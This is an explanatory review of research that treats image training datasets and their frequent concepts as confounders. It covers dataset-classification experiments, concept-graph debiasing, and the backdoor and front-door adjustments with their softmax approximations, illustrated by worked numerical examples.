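# Training datasets as confounders in image models: estimating their concepts and removing them from features

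## What does it mean for a training dataset to confound an image model?

An image model is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns information about it, such as a category, a caption or an answer to a question. Engineers build it from a training dataset, a large set of pictures that people have labelled or captioned, rather than by writing rules for what an apple looks like. They adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels and captions. Anything in the dataset that helps predict the right output can affect the weights, including patterns that reflect only how the pictures were collected.

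A line of research that began around 2020, much of it in image captioning, treats this as a problem of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from mere correlations. Its central claim is that the training dataset acts as a confounder, meaning a common cause of both what the model extracts from an image and the words or labels paired with that image. If so, people who train image models can use the methods statisticians have developed for confounded data. How far the claim holds depends a good deal on what "the dataset" means, and researchers have not always used the term in the same way.

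### Features, pre-training and spurious correlation

A network processes a picture in stages, each of which outputs lists of numbers called vectors. The vectors from the later stages are the image's features, a compressed description that the last part of the network uses to produce a label or a sentence. Captioning systems often use one vector for each region where an object detector has marked a likely object, such as an apple, a table or a person.

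Few research groups train their own feature extractor. They build on one that has already been trained on a large dataset, often for a different task, which is called pre-training. The captioning systems that started this literature used a detector from a network pre-trained on a dataset called Visual Genome, then learned to write sentences from MS COCO, a standard collection of photographs with five captions each. This second round of training doesn't require Visual Genome, but that dataset still influences the model through the pre-trained weights.

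Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, give the example of training a network to tell sea turtles from tortoises. Most pictures of sea turtles have a blue sea in the background, while tortoises appear against all sorts of backgrounds. A network trained only to minimize error on these pictures will probably rely on the blue, whereas a marine biologist would look at the feet or the shell. The link between blue and "sea turtle" is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but may not hold where someone uses the model.

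An ordinary test does not expose the shortcut, because researchers usually split one dataset at random and hold back part of it for testing. These test pictures are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source with the same mix of turtles and seas, so a model that relies on blue water scores well on them. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses pictures from a different distribution, such as sea turtles on sand, and the model's score can fall. The label "OOD" is vague, since pictures can differ in many ways, and Liu and colleagues insist that anyone who studies robustness must specify what the model is robust against. They also put "causal" and "spurious" in quotation marks, because which features one wants depends on the use, and blue water would help someone sort holiday photographs by habitat.

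### Confounders, arrows and the do-operator

A confounder is a variable that causes two others and so makes them correlate, even if neither affects the other. *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (Yang, Zhang and Cai, 2023), the work that treated the dataset as the confounder, gives an example from peer review. Reviewers accept papers with colourful figures more often than papers with drab ones, because good papers tend to have colourful figures and reviewers accept good papers. The confounder is the paper's quality, so adding colour to a bad paper will not get it accepted.

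A causal graph is a drawing of claims like these. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the one directly affects the other. For a captioning model, three points are enough:

> image features ← training dataset → caption
>
> image features → caption

The arrow users care about is the one from features to caption, since a caption should depend on what the picture shows. People ask whether pixels can cause words. Liu and colleagues answer that the pixels cause annotators to label the images in a certain way. That explanation seems adequate here, and it works for captions as well as labels.

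A backdoor path is any route between the features and the caption that starts with an arrow pointing into the features. The drawing contains one, which runs from the features to the dataset and then to the caption. Both this path and the direct arrow create correlation between the features and the caption, and a model that learns to predict captions from features mixes the two together.

The do-operator is a notation for separating the features' direct effect on the caption from the association that comes through the backdoor path. P(caption | features) is the probability of a caption among pictures that happen to have certain features. P(caption | do(features)) is its probability if someone intervened to set those features. The intervention deletes every arrow that points into the features, so the backdoor path disappears and the direct arrow remains.

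The conditional and interventional probabilities can differ greatly. *DeVLBert* (2021), which applies this distinction to pre-training a model for images and text, puts the probability of "shirt" given "instrument" at 5.98% and given do("instrument") at 3.09%. About half of the apparent link therefore disappears when instruments are set rather than just observed. No experiment placed instruments in scenes, however. The lower figure was calculated by assuming a particular set of common causes, and a different set would generally give a different figure.

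The standard way to estimate the effect of an intervention from existing data is backdoor adjustment, which compares cases that share the same value of the confounder and then averages the results across those values. In *Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning*, a review of causal methods for image models, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022) state that this requires determining in advance what the confounder is, and that biases in images are complex and hard to tell apart. When the confounder can't be observed, researchers can fall back on front-door adjustment, which works through an intermediate variable.

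### The red apple

Most apples in the pictures that people collect and caption are red. A captioning model that recognises an apple can therefore write "red" without using any information about the apple's colour, and it will usually be right. But it may also write "red apple" when the apple is green. Yang and colleagues treat this as the typical example of a dataset causing a captioning model to make mistakes.

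If 90% of the apples in a hypothetical training dataset are red, a model that always writes "red" is correct for about 90% of the apples in an in-distribution test. On a test where 90% of the apples are green, it is correct for only about 10%.

In a follow-up, *Causal Attention for Vision-Language Tasks*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that collecting more pictures won't correct the imbalance, because it exists in the world. There are more red apples than green ones and more people standing than dancing, so a larger collection reproduces those proportions. They counted pairs of concepts in the pre-training data of LXMERT, a model for tasks such as answering questions about pictures, and found "sport" together with "man" 213 times as often as "sport" together with "screen". In their example, the model is asked what sport a screen is showing. It gives weight to the correct part of the picture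 before pre-training, but to the wrong part afterwards. They show three such cases, which illustrate the problem but don't measure how often it occurs.

They go further and claim that a model trained on the correlation alone can never identify the true effect of the picture, however much data it has. The red apple example does not quite support this. A bigger dataset also has more green apples, and a model that always writes "red" is penalised for each one. If the colour is plainly present in the features, a model that fits the training data closely enough will call green apples green, whatever the proportions. The shortcut is useful when the colour is hard to read, when the features have lost it, or when training ends before the rare cases have had much effect, all of which happen in practice. These conditions depend on the particular model and its training, which the three-point drawing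 does not show.

### Two things that "the dataset" can mean

*Deconfounded Image Captioning* first circulated in 2020, and a revised version appeared in a journal in November 2023. The two versions have different things at the top of their causal diagrams.

In the 2020 paper, the confounder is the pre-training dataset, which shaped the feature extractor but which the extractor's later users have discarded. The causal arrow from the dataset to the features is easy to justify, since the extractor learned its weights from that dataset. Whoever builds the captioner no longer has access to the dataset, so the confounder counts as unobserved, which is the paper's reason for using front-door adjustment.

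In the revised paper, the confounder is the set of concepts that occur often in the training data. A concept is a property that a person could name, such as an object, a colour or a setting. "Apple" and "red" are both common and often occur together, which affects what the features pick out as well as which words the model tends to produce. With this reading, one can at least imagine sorting the pictures by the value of the confounder, for example by whether they contain apples, contain red things or were taken in a street.

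The concept reading is easier to defend because a common cause produces a correlation only if it varies, and the pre-training dataset is fixed for any one model. Every image passes through weights trained on the same dataset, Visual Genome, so there are no cases with a different value to compare. To try a backdoor adjustment in 2020, Yang and colleagues had to replace the dataset with something that varies, and they used a list of 80 object categories from MS COCO. They were already treating the confounder as a list of concepts before the revision made this explicit.

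In the causal-attention paper, Yang and colleagues give another formulation, similar to the list of concepts. They describe the confounder as common sense, such as the knowledge that a person can ride a horse. The dataset's curator observes and captures this knowledge, so it influences which scenes the dataset includes. It also influences which objects a detector can name, and the caption gets its words from those objects. A model trained on many pictures of people riding horses will tend to connect the person with the horse and write "riding", even when the person is driving a carriage. If carriages are more common than riders where the model is used, what it learned from the training data no longer applies.

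This explains the arrows more believably than a discarded set of files does. But it also moves the cause from the dataset to the world that the dataset samples, and a correlation that comes from the world will often still be there when someone uses the model.

### A known nuisance and an unknown list

The sea turtles are an easier problem than the apples because the background is already known to cause the trouble. The background takes only a few values, such as water, sand and grass, and anyone patient enough can label it in each picture or photograph sea turtles on a beach. Nobody disputes that the answer in this task should not depend on the background.

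None of this applies when the confounder is everything that occurs often in a dataset. Nobody has listed these concepts, and none of them would always be a nuisance. The model should rely on the concept "apple" to write the word "apple", but not to write "red". *Show Deconfound and Tell* (2022) gives a similar example with cake. If forks appear beside cake more often than spoons do, a captioner tends to write "fork" for a picture that contains a spoon. The paper treats the visual features of the cake and the vector for the word "cake" as two confounders, so a single concept can mislead the model through both the picture and the language.

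Sometimes the concept is missing from the annotations. *Dependent Multi-Task Learning with Causal Intervention for Image Captioning* (2021) gives the example of "female", which affects both the long hair visible in a picture and the word "woman" in the caption, but may not be labelled. The paper proposes inferring it from a stand-in such as "girl". A concept that has no label and has to be estimated in this way is a latent concept, and most of the candidates in any sizeable dataset will be latent. The example is a little awkward for the approach, because being female is a good reason for a caption to say "woman". The shortcut to remove is the one from long hair to the word.

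Anyone who treats the dataset as a confounder must still answer two questions that the causal graph cannot settle. The first is whether the concepts can be estimated from data that doesn't label them, and accurately enough that the estimates are common causes of features and words rather than just frequent in the data. The second is whether removing the concepts' influence improves a model's performance on new images. Good estimates would not guarantee an improvement. If apples outside the training data are also mostly red, removing the association between apples and red discards useful information.

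## Which concepts distinguish one image dataset from another?

The claim that a dataset's concepts influence a model depends on datasets having distinctive contents. Researchers can test this through dataset classification, in which they mix pictures from several datasets and train a classifier to identify where each picture came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the same visual world, no classifier could do better than chance on new pictures. Classifiers easily do better than chance, but it is much less clear how far they rely on concepts that a person could name.

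### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, introduced the task of identifying which dataset an image came from as a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 training images from each of 12 datasets then popular in object recognition and trained a linear classifier on hand-designed summaries of the images, such as small thumbnails. The best version identified the right dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy kept rising without levelling off as they added training images.

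Part of this is unsurprising, because some of the datasets focused on whole scenes and others on single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test with cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier still reached 61%, against 20% for guessing. Among the cars it most easily matched to their dataset, those from Caltech-101 mostly appeared in side view, those from ImageNet tended to be racing cars, and those from LabelMe were often partly hidden by small objects. "Racing car" would fit on a list of concepts, but a preference for side views is harder to express as an object or a colour.

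They also measured whether such differences affect a useful task. Classifiers trained to find pictures containing cars had an average precision (a score that rewards ranking pictures with cars above pictures without them) of 53.4% on their own dataset and 27.5% on the others. For pictures of people, however, classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC or ImageNet scored higher on the other datasets than on their own, mainly because two of the others were easy. A cross-dataset score therefore depends on both the training data and the difficulty of the test pictures.

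### The same game with web-scale datasets

Datasets have since grown much larger, and their builders have tried to make them more diverse. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game, mainly with three large datasets. YFCC holds 100 million photographs from Flickr, CC holds 12 million captioned images from the web, and DataComp holds a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A network trained on a million images from each dataset identified the source of 84.7% of new images, while guessing would get 33.3% right.

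Liu and He then added three more datasets and tried all 20 ways of choosing three from the six. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. It fell below 80% only in the four combinations that include both DataComp and LAION, which both come from Common Crawl. Datasets with a shared source are evidently harder to tell apart.

As a control, they randomly divided YFCC into three pseudo-datasets. Networks could memorise small training sets but did no better than guessing on new images, so the 84.7% accuracy must reflect real differences between the original datasets.

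Two further results make it doubtful that those differences are mainly in objects and scenes. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged only 45.4% accuracy, while a network with only about 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. People should be much better than such a small network at noticing objects and scenes.

Liu and He tested whether networks rely on low-level traces such as JPEG compression. They blurred the images, added noise, altered the colours or lowered the resolution, then trained new networks on the results. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 81% except under the most severe change, a reduction to 32 by 32 pixels, which lowered it to 68.4%. They concluded that low-level traces are not the main factor.

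### Taking the images apart

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tried to find out what information the networks use to identify the dataset. They altered every image so that only one kind of information remained, trained a new network on the altered images and recorded how often it still identified the dataset. Their reference accuracy on unaltered images was 82.0%, slightly below Liu and He's because they trained for less time.

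| What remains of each image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0% |
| Average colour only | 48.5% |
| All pixels, in random positions | 52.2% |
| Small patches of 16 by 16 pixels, rearranged | about 80% |
| Fine detail and texture, without smooth areas | 79.2% |
| Smooth areas, without fine detail | 70.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| Map of object types, pixel by pixel | 69.8% |
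| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| List of objects present | about 52% |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Paragraph-long caption | 66.1% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

The kinds of information overlap, so these figures are not separate shares of the 82%. The outline of a tree, for example, shows both a shape and an object. When Zeng and colleagues gave a network both outlines and labelled boxes, it did no better than with outlines alone. Combining labelled boxes with shuffled pixels raised accuracy to 68.9%, which suggests that colour and objects carry partly separate information.

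Colour alone mostly separates YFCC from CC and DataComp. YFCC's photographs are darker on average, whereas CC and DataComp have similar colours, and the network often confused the two.

The list of objects in an image matters most for the confounder argument, since Yang and colleagues used such a list to stand in for a dataset. When Zeng and colleagues predicted which dataset an image came from, their accuracy was about 19 points above guessing with the object list and 49 points above with the full image. They used a simple linear model for the list, and a more flexible one might do better. Still, such a list seems to miss much of what makes a dataset recognisable.

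### Traces of the original image size

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, suggest that such small networks outperform people by detecting traces of image resizing. Original image sizes tend to differ between the three datasets. Networks need inputs of one fixed size, and resizing leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. Blurring or recolouring an image may not remove these traces.

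To test this, Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks to identify which dataset an image came from, then gave them computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. Of 1,000 textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. In another test, the researchers shrank every real image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the standard size, and accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.

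The textures show convincingly that networks can use image size, but not how much they rely on it when the picture also contains a street or a product. Shrinking an image removes real detail along with the traces. In a third experiment, networks reached 88% to 89% accuracy using the difference between each image and a resized copy of it, but that difference also retains the edges of objects.

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose measuring differences in content without training on dataset labels. They grouped the images into three clusters using features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images, and checked how well the clusters matched the datasets. The match was 46.95%, not far above the 33.3% expected by chance, and they conclude that the datasets differ much less in content than earlier work suggested.

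That conclusion seems too strong. Suppose outdoor scenes make up 30% of one dataset and 10% of another. If clustering divided an equal number of pictures from each into "outdoor" and "indoor", the clusters would match the datasets for only 60% of the pictures, against 50% by chance, even though outdoor scenes are three times as common in the first dataset. A classifier trained on dataset labels can combine many such differences, whereas clustering finds only the broadest groupings. The captions are better evidence, because they contain no pixels and still allowed the datasets to be identified with 66% accuracy. The captioning model may have added biases, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, but it's hard to see how image size alone could produce that figure.

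Like image size, JPEG compression and camera model can differ between datasets. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that both affect which images a pre-trained network represents as similar. A list of objects, colours and settings would not include these properties, so adjusting for such a list could leave their influence in place.

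### Streets, products and people

The studies agree on several concepts that distinguish the three datasets. YFCC has more outdoor scenes, and the objects that best identify it include traffic lights, clock towers and telephone poles. DataComp has more products, logos and plain backgrounds. CC has many indoor scenes and a lot of clothing.

The way people assembled the datasets plausibly explains these differences. Flickr users upload landscapes and personal photographs. DataComp's builders kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, which mostly show single objects. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is why DataComp's images contain the fewest kinds of object.

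The studies associate people with different datasets. Zeng and colleagues associate groups and social activities with YFCC. They found the same pattern with VisDiff, a program from *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) that uses captions to propose differences between two sets of images and then ranks those differences. Saleknia and Sabokrou associate people with CC, but they looked only at images that their clustering had placed correctly, and they grouped people with indoor scenes and clothing. The concepts that appear to characterise a dataset therefore depend partly on the method and on which images researchers inspect.

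### When a difference becomes a confounder

A concept can distinguish two datasets without being a common cause of features and labels in either. The darkness of YFCC's images helps a classifier identify the dataset, but it doesn't harm a captioning model if dark and bright pictures of apples have the same captions.

Dataset classification can flag harmless differences and miss the correlation that started this literature. If red apples were equally common in every dataset, they wouldn't help tell the datasets apart, but they could still mislead a captioning model trained on any of them. Zeng and colleagues also note that the method requires several datasets, so it can't reveal the bias of a single dataset.

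When engineers train one model on several datasets, the source varies from image to image. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a classifier that identified which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from almost perfectly, against 25% for guessing. Possible clues include the scanner, the image processing and text printed on the X-ray. If one collection had far more patients with pneumonia, a model trained on all four could use traces of the scanner to predict pneumonia. The collection would then be a confounder in the ordinary sense, because it would affect both the appearance of the X-ray and the chance of the diagnosis.

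However, mixing datasets is not necessarily harmful. Liu and He trained feature extractors without labels on each of their six datasets and on an equal mixture of all six. Each single-dataset extractor performed best on the dataset it was trained on, but the extractor trained on the mixture had the lowest average error across the six.

### Counting concepts within one dataset

A more direct approach is to examine which concepts accompany which labels within a single dataset. *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called ConBias, which represents the dataset as a graph with a point for every class label and every concept. A line joins two points if their labels or concepts appear together in an image, and its weight is the number of such images.

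ConBias then looks for cliques, sets of points that are all joined to one another. It keeps the combinations of concepts that occur with every class and compares how often they occur in each. Suppose "beach" and "ocean" appear together in 300 pictures of waterbirds but only 20 of landbirds. ConBias sets a target of 280 new pictures of landbirds with both, to make up the difference. It begins with the largest combinations, because each new picture of a beach and an ocean also adds to the separate counts for "beach" and "ocean".

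An image generator produces a background containing the requested concepts, and the program pastes in a bird cut from an original photograph. Chakraborty and colleagues then retrain the classifier on the old and new pictures together.

They tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset built with 95% of landbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. On test pictures with the backgrounds swapped, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 69.3%. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are misleading, it rose from 40.5% to 52.9%, just above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. On COCO-GB, where the task is to tell men from women and most objects appear more often with men, accuracy went from 51.9% to 51.4%. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to having added too few pictures, and report that results improved with up to about 1,000 new pictures, then got worse.

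The concept counts account for only part of the gain on Waterbirds. RandAug, a standard technique that randomly distorts training images without using any information about concepts, reached 60.2%. When Chakraborty and colleagues kept their concept counts but used a different image-editing program, which can alter the bird as well as the background, they got 60.5%. The remaining nine points seem to depend on preserving the original bird. The graph's larger combinations also made little difference on UrbanCars, scoring 53.2% compared with 51.9% for balancing the backgrounds alone.

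Even so, the experiment shows that changing how often a concept accompanies a label changes a particular prediction, which dataset classification can't show. But the correlations in Waterbirds and UrbanCars were planted deliberately, and ConBias requires a list of the concepts in every image.

It also doesn't show which imbalances to correct. The concept list for Waterbirds contains "pelican" and "duck" as well as "ocean", and a classifier should associate pelicans with waterbirds. *ConceptScope* (2025) addresses this by sorting concepts into "target", "context" and "bias" by their relevance to each class. It found the known background problem in Waterbirds and some previously unannotated biases in ImageNet.

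Chakraborty and colleagues also examined ImageNet, which has no deliberately planted correlations. Among its vehicle classes, trams appear disproportionately often in images of cabs, and prisons in images of ambulances. They reported these counts but did not retrain a classifier on balanced images, so it remains unknown whether a tram in the background makes a network more likely to predict "cab".

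## What does cutting the link between concepts and features compute?

ConBias weakens the link between a concept and a label by adding pictures to the dataset. Deconfounding methods keep the dataset unchanged and instead change the quantity the model is meant to estimate. They use two formulas from causal inference, the backdoor and front-door adjustments, usually with an approximation that makes them practical to compute in a neural network.

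### Deriving the backdoor adjustment

Let X stand for an image's features, Y for its label or caption, and d for one value of the confounder. For simplicity, suppose that each image has exactly one value of d, such as "apple" or "banana", so that these values divide the dataset into strata. Ordinary training fits P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the features. By the rules of probability, this is an average over the strata:

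> P(Y | X) = Σ_d P(Y | X, d) P(d | X)

Σ_d means adding up the terms for every value of d. P(Y | X, d) is the probability of the label among images that have features X and belong to stratum d. Each stratum's weight, P(d | X), is the share of images with features X that belong to it.

The equation holds for any three variables, so it involves no causal assumption yet. The causal step comes from the do-operator, and Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, shows how it changes the probabilities. With the concept in place of the dataset, the three-point graph makes the joint probability a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

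> P(d, X, Y) = P(d) P(X | d) P(Y | X, d)

Deleting the arrow into the features removes the factor P(X | d) and leaves the other two as they were. Adding up what remains over all values of d gives the backdoor adjustment:

> P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_d P(Y | X, d) P(d)

The two averages differ only in their weights. The adjustment replaces P(d | X), the share of stratum d among images with these features, with P(d), its share of the whole dataset. These shares would be equal if the concept and features were independent, as they are in a graph with no arrow between them, so the adjustment is said to "cut" the arrow. It doesn't change the images or how much information the features contain about the concept.

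Yang and colleagues use this comparison to explain the red apple. If the feature extractor works well, P(apple | features) is close to 1 for any picture of an apple. The ordinary average then reduces to a single term, the probability of a caption given the features and "apple", and most captions in that stratum mention red. After the adjustment, "apple" is weighted only by its overall probability, P(apple), and the other concepts get the rest of the weight.

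The adjustment is easiest to trust when the confounder has few values and comes before the supposed cause. *An Introduction to Causal Modelling* (Baishya and Srinivasan, 2025) gives an invented example in which 7 of 13 patients die after a heart transplant, compared with 3 of 7 who don't have one. But critically ill patients receive transplants more often, and two thirds of them die with or without one. Among stable patients, a quarter die with or without one. Weighting the critical and stable groups by their overall size gives a 50% risk of death either way, so the apparent harm came entirely from critically ill patients receiving more of the transplants.

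### A circle on the right

The same calculation works for a small invented dataset of 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits, half of them zeros and half ones. Ninety percent of the zeros are on the left of the picture, and 90% of the ones are on the right. A network classifies each shape as a circle or a stroke and is right for 80% of the digits. Its mistakes are equally common on the left and the right.

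On the left, the network classifies 360 zeros and 10 ones as circles, so a circle there is a zero with probability 0.97. On the right, it classifies 40 zeros and 90 ones as circles, so a circle there is a zero with probability 0.31. An ordinary classifier with access to both shape and position will therefore label a circle on the right a "one".

If we now treat position as the confounder, both strata get a weight of 0.5 because each side has 500 pictures. The adjusted score for "zero", given a circle, is 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.31 = 0.64, wherever the circle is.

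| Shape reading | Position | Ordinary probability of "zero" | Adjusted score for "zero" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Left | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Circle | Right | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Stroke | Left | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Stroke | Right | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Every circle now scores above one half and every stroke below it, so the decision follows the shape.

Of the 500 circles, 400 are zeros, a share of 0.80, while the adjusted score is 0.64. Both numbers are averages over the two positions. The share weights each position by the fraction of circles found there, which is 74% for the left. The adjustment gives more weight to the right, where few of the circles are zeros. An adjusted score can therefore lead to the right decision and still be a poor estimate of how often that decision is correct.

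The value 0.64 is a causal effect, P(zero | do(circle)), only if position is a common cause of the shape reading and the label, as the graph assumes. But the digit could just as well come first and affect both the reading and the position. Forcing the reading to "circle" would then leave every digit unchanged, and the probability of a zero would stay at 0.50. Both accounts fit the same 1,000 pictures, so counting pictures can't show which is right.

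The adjusted score also becomes less useful as the correlation gets stronger. If 99% of the zeros were on the left and 99% of the ones on the right, a circle would score 0.52. With a perfect correlation, circles and strokes would both score 0.50, because each position would have only one digit and the shape would add no information beyond the position.

### What the backdoor formula requires

According to Pearl, the variables that someone adjusts for must together block every backdoor path, and none of them may be an effect of the supposed cause. For example, an estimate of how smoking affects lung cancer shouldn't adjust for tar in the lungs, because smoking puts it there and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect.

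The first condition means that the adjustment has to include every relevant confounder. If the zeros also tend to be in blue ink, averaging over position alone leaves the ink's influence in place, so the strata must combine position and color, as in "left and blue". The number of strata grows quickly with the number of concepts, and twenty concepts that can each be present or absent make more than a million strata.

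The formula also requires overlap, meaning that images with the features in question must occur in every stratum. If a stratum d has no such images, P(Y | X, d) cannot be estimated from the data. Baishya and Srinivasan, who call this requirement positivity, point out that an effect cannot be estimated in a stratum that lacks one of the cases to compare. They advise restricting the question to strata that have both.

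The digits satisfy this condition if X is only the shape reading, since there are 370 circles on the left and 130 on the right. If X is the whole picture, they fail it, because a picture of a circle on the right can't belong to the left-hand stratum, so there would be nothing to average. The same problem arises with features that plainly show an apple, because no images with those features belong to the stratum without apples. A network will still output a number for that combination, but the number is an extrapolation that can't be checked against any training image.

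Data can in principle test overlap, but not whether the list of confounders is complete. Pearl explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that a single causal assumption can't be tested in isolation, although all the assumptions in a graph together often have testable consequences. Those consequences come from missing arrows. The three-point graph has an arrow between every pair of points, so no dataset could contradict it.

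### The front-door adjustment

The front-door adjustment is for confounders that nobody can observe. It relies on a mediator, a variable z through which the features affect the label. Pearl's example is again smoking and lung cancer, with tar in the lungs as the mediator. The unobserved confounder is a gene that might cause both cancer and a craving for nicotine.

Three conditions are sufficient. The mediator must carry the whole effect, meaning that smoking causes cancer only through tar. No backdoor path from smoking to tar can be open, a condition that would fail if the gene also affected how much tar the lungs retain. And smoking must block every backdoor path from tar to cancer.

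The derivation has two steps. The first estimates the effect of the features on the mediator. The only backdoor path between them runs from the features to the confounder, then to the label, and back to the mediator:

> X ← confounder → Y ← z

Two arrows meet at Y, so the path through Y carries no correlation unless we condition on Y. P(z | do(X)) therefore equals P(z | X).

The second step estimates the effect of the mediator on the label. Here the backdoor path is open, because the confounder affects both the features that produce the mediator and the label. Sorting the data by the features blocks this path, so an ordinary backdoor adjustment works, with the features as the strata. Putting the two steps together gives:

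> P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(z | X) Σ_x P(Y | z, x) P(x)

Capital X is the set of features whose effect we want to know, and lowercase x ranges over the features of all the images.

In an invented example, half of a population smokes, and 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. Cancer affects 40% of smokers with tar and 30% of smokers without it, and 20% of non-smokers with tar and 10% of non-smokers without it. Averaged over smokers and non-smokers, the risk is 30% with tar and 20% without. Making everyone smoke would therefore give a risk of 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 20% = 29%, and preventing everyone from smoking would give 21%. The observed rates are 39% for smokers and 11% for non-smokers, so most of the observed difference comes from the gene.

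The two kinds of x need to stay separate. In their review of causal methods for image models, Liu and colleagues use a single x for both. Read literally, their formula sums to P(Y), the overall frequency of the label, regardless of what the image shows.

*Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (Wu and Robeva, 2026) shows that the formula still works in some graphs where the second condition, the third or both fail. The first condition is necessary, because if any route from cause to outcome bypasses the mediator, the formula gives the wrong answer for some distributions that fit the graph. In the proof, the entire effect takes such a route and the formula returns P(Y), as if there were no effect.

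This calculation needs overlap too, meaning that some smokers have no tar and some non-smokers have it. If a network computes the mediator from the features by a fixed rule, the same features always produce the same mediator, so the data contain no evidence of what a different mediator would have done. The front-door adjustment therefore doesn't require observing the confounder, but it places demanding requirements on the mediator. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, a guide to causal diagrams, says the adjustment is rarely used in practice.

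### Moving the average inside the softmax

Computing either adjustment exactly would be slow, because a network would have to run once for every value of the confounder, for each image and, in captioning, for each word. Yang and colleagues average over three variables at once, which multiplies the number of runs. They and others therefore use an approximation, the normalised weighted geometric mean (NWGM), which needs only one run.

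The method depends on the softmax, the last step of most classifiers. The network gives each possible label a score g, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Backdoor adjustment requires the ordinary weighted average of these probabilities over the strata. A weighted geometric mean instead raises each probability to the power of its weight P(d) and multiplies the results.

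Multiplying powers of e is the same as adding their exponents, so the product depends only on the weighted sum of the scores. Dividing by the total again makes the results add up to 1:

> NWGM = softmax(Σ_d P(d) g(X, d))

This equation is exact. *Understanding Dropout* (Baldi and Sadowski) proves the two-label version while studying dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The approximation comes from replacing the ordinary average in the adjustment formula with the geometric mean.

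A second step moves the average further back, from the scores to the vectors that represent the concepts. The network then runs once, with the average vector Σ_d P(d) d as an input. This is exact if the scores depend on the concept vector linearly, that is, only through multiplying by fixed weights and adding. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) reports the same limit for dropout, where the one-run shortcut matches the geometric mean exactly for a single softmax layer or a network without non-linear steps, but only approximately for deeper networks with non-linear steps. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the layer before the softmax in their captioning models isn't linear, and justify the shortcut by the better results they observed.

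The digits example shows how much the first approximation can matter. The odds that a circle is a zero are 36 to 1 on the left and 4 to 9 on the right. With equal weights, the geometric mean of these odds is 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. The backdoor adjustment averages the probabilities instead, which gives 0.64. The share of circles that are zeros is also 0.80, but only because position happens to multiply the odds by nine on one side and divide them by nine on the other. Someone who only wants a classifier that ignores position might prefer 0.80, even though it isn't the result of the backdoor adjustment.

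Baldi and Sadowski say that NWGM is exact only when all the probabilities being averaged are identical, but it is also exact in a few other cases. For example, the arithmetic mean and the NWGM of 0.3 and 0.7 with equal weights are both 0.5 by symmetry. The approximation is safest when every stratum gives the same probability, but then there is nothing to adjust, because changing the weights has no effect.

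They also estimate the error. If E is the true average of the probabilities and V is their variance, the gap between E and the NWGM is roughly V(1 − 2E)/(1 − 2V), which they conclude is always small. For the circle, this estimate gives a gap of 0.04, while the real gap is 0.16. The estimate assumes that the probabilities are not too far from one half, and the gap can be larger when they are extreme. For example, with equal weights, 0.5 and 0.9999 have an average of 0.75 but an NWGM of 0.99.

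In simulations with a network that classified handwritten digits, Baldi and Sadowski found that the difference between the true average and the one-run result grew only slowly from layer to layer. This is good evidence for using one run to approximate the average in dropout, where the average is over random versions of one network. It is little evidence for doing the same with an average over concepts, which can change the probability of a word far more.

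Dropout also leaves more freedom than the backdoor formula to choose between an ordinary average and a geometric mean. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) shows that the two means correspond to different models, and that training with dropout is compatible with both. The backdoor formula is derived as an ordinary average, so using a geometric mean changes the quantity being estimated. Even so, the same geometric-mean derivation appears in *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog* (2019), about conversations that refer to a picture, and in *Causal Intervention for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2020), about marking which pixels belong to which object.

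### When the adjustment turns into a constant

The average concept vector Σ_d P(d) d depends only on overall frequencies, so it is the same for every image. If the scores are linear in both the features and the concept vector, including this average adds a fixed number to each label's score. Ordinary classifiers already learn such a number, called a bias, so the supposedly deconfounded model that the two steps produce has the same form as a model with no confounder and fits the same P(Y | X).

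Yang and colleagues noticed part of this problem. They write in their supplement that without further changes one of their averages would "degrade to a fixed vector". They therefore let the weights depend on the caption written so far, although they say that their causal graph calls for P(d)-style weights, which do not depend on it. But the network's internal summary of that caption also includes information from the image's features, so the weights can again depend on the image. Replacing P(d | X) with P(d) was supposed to prevent this.

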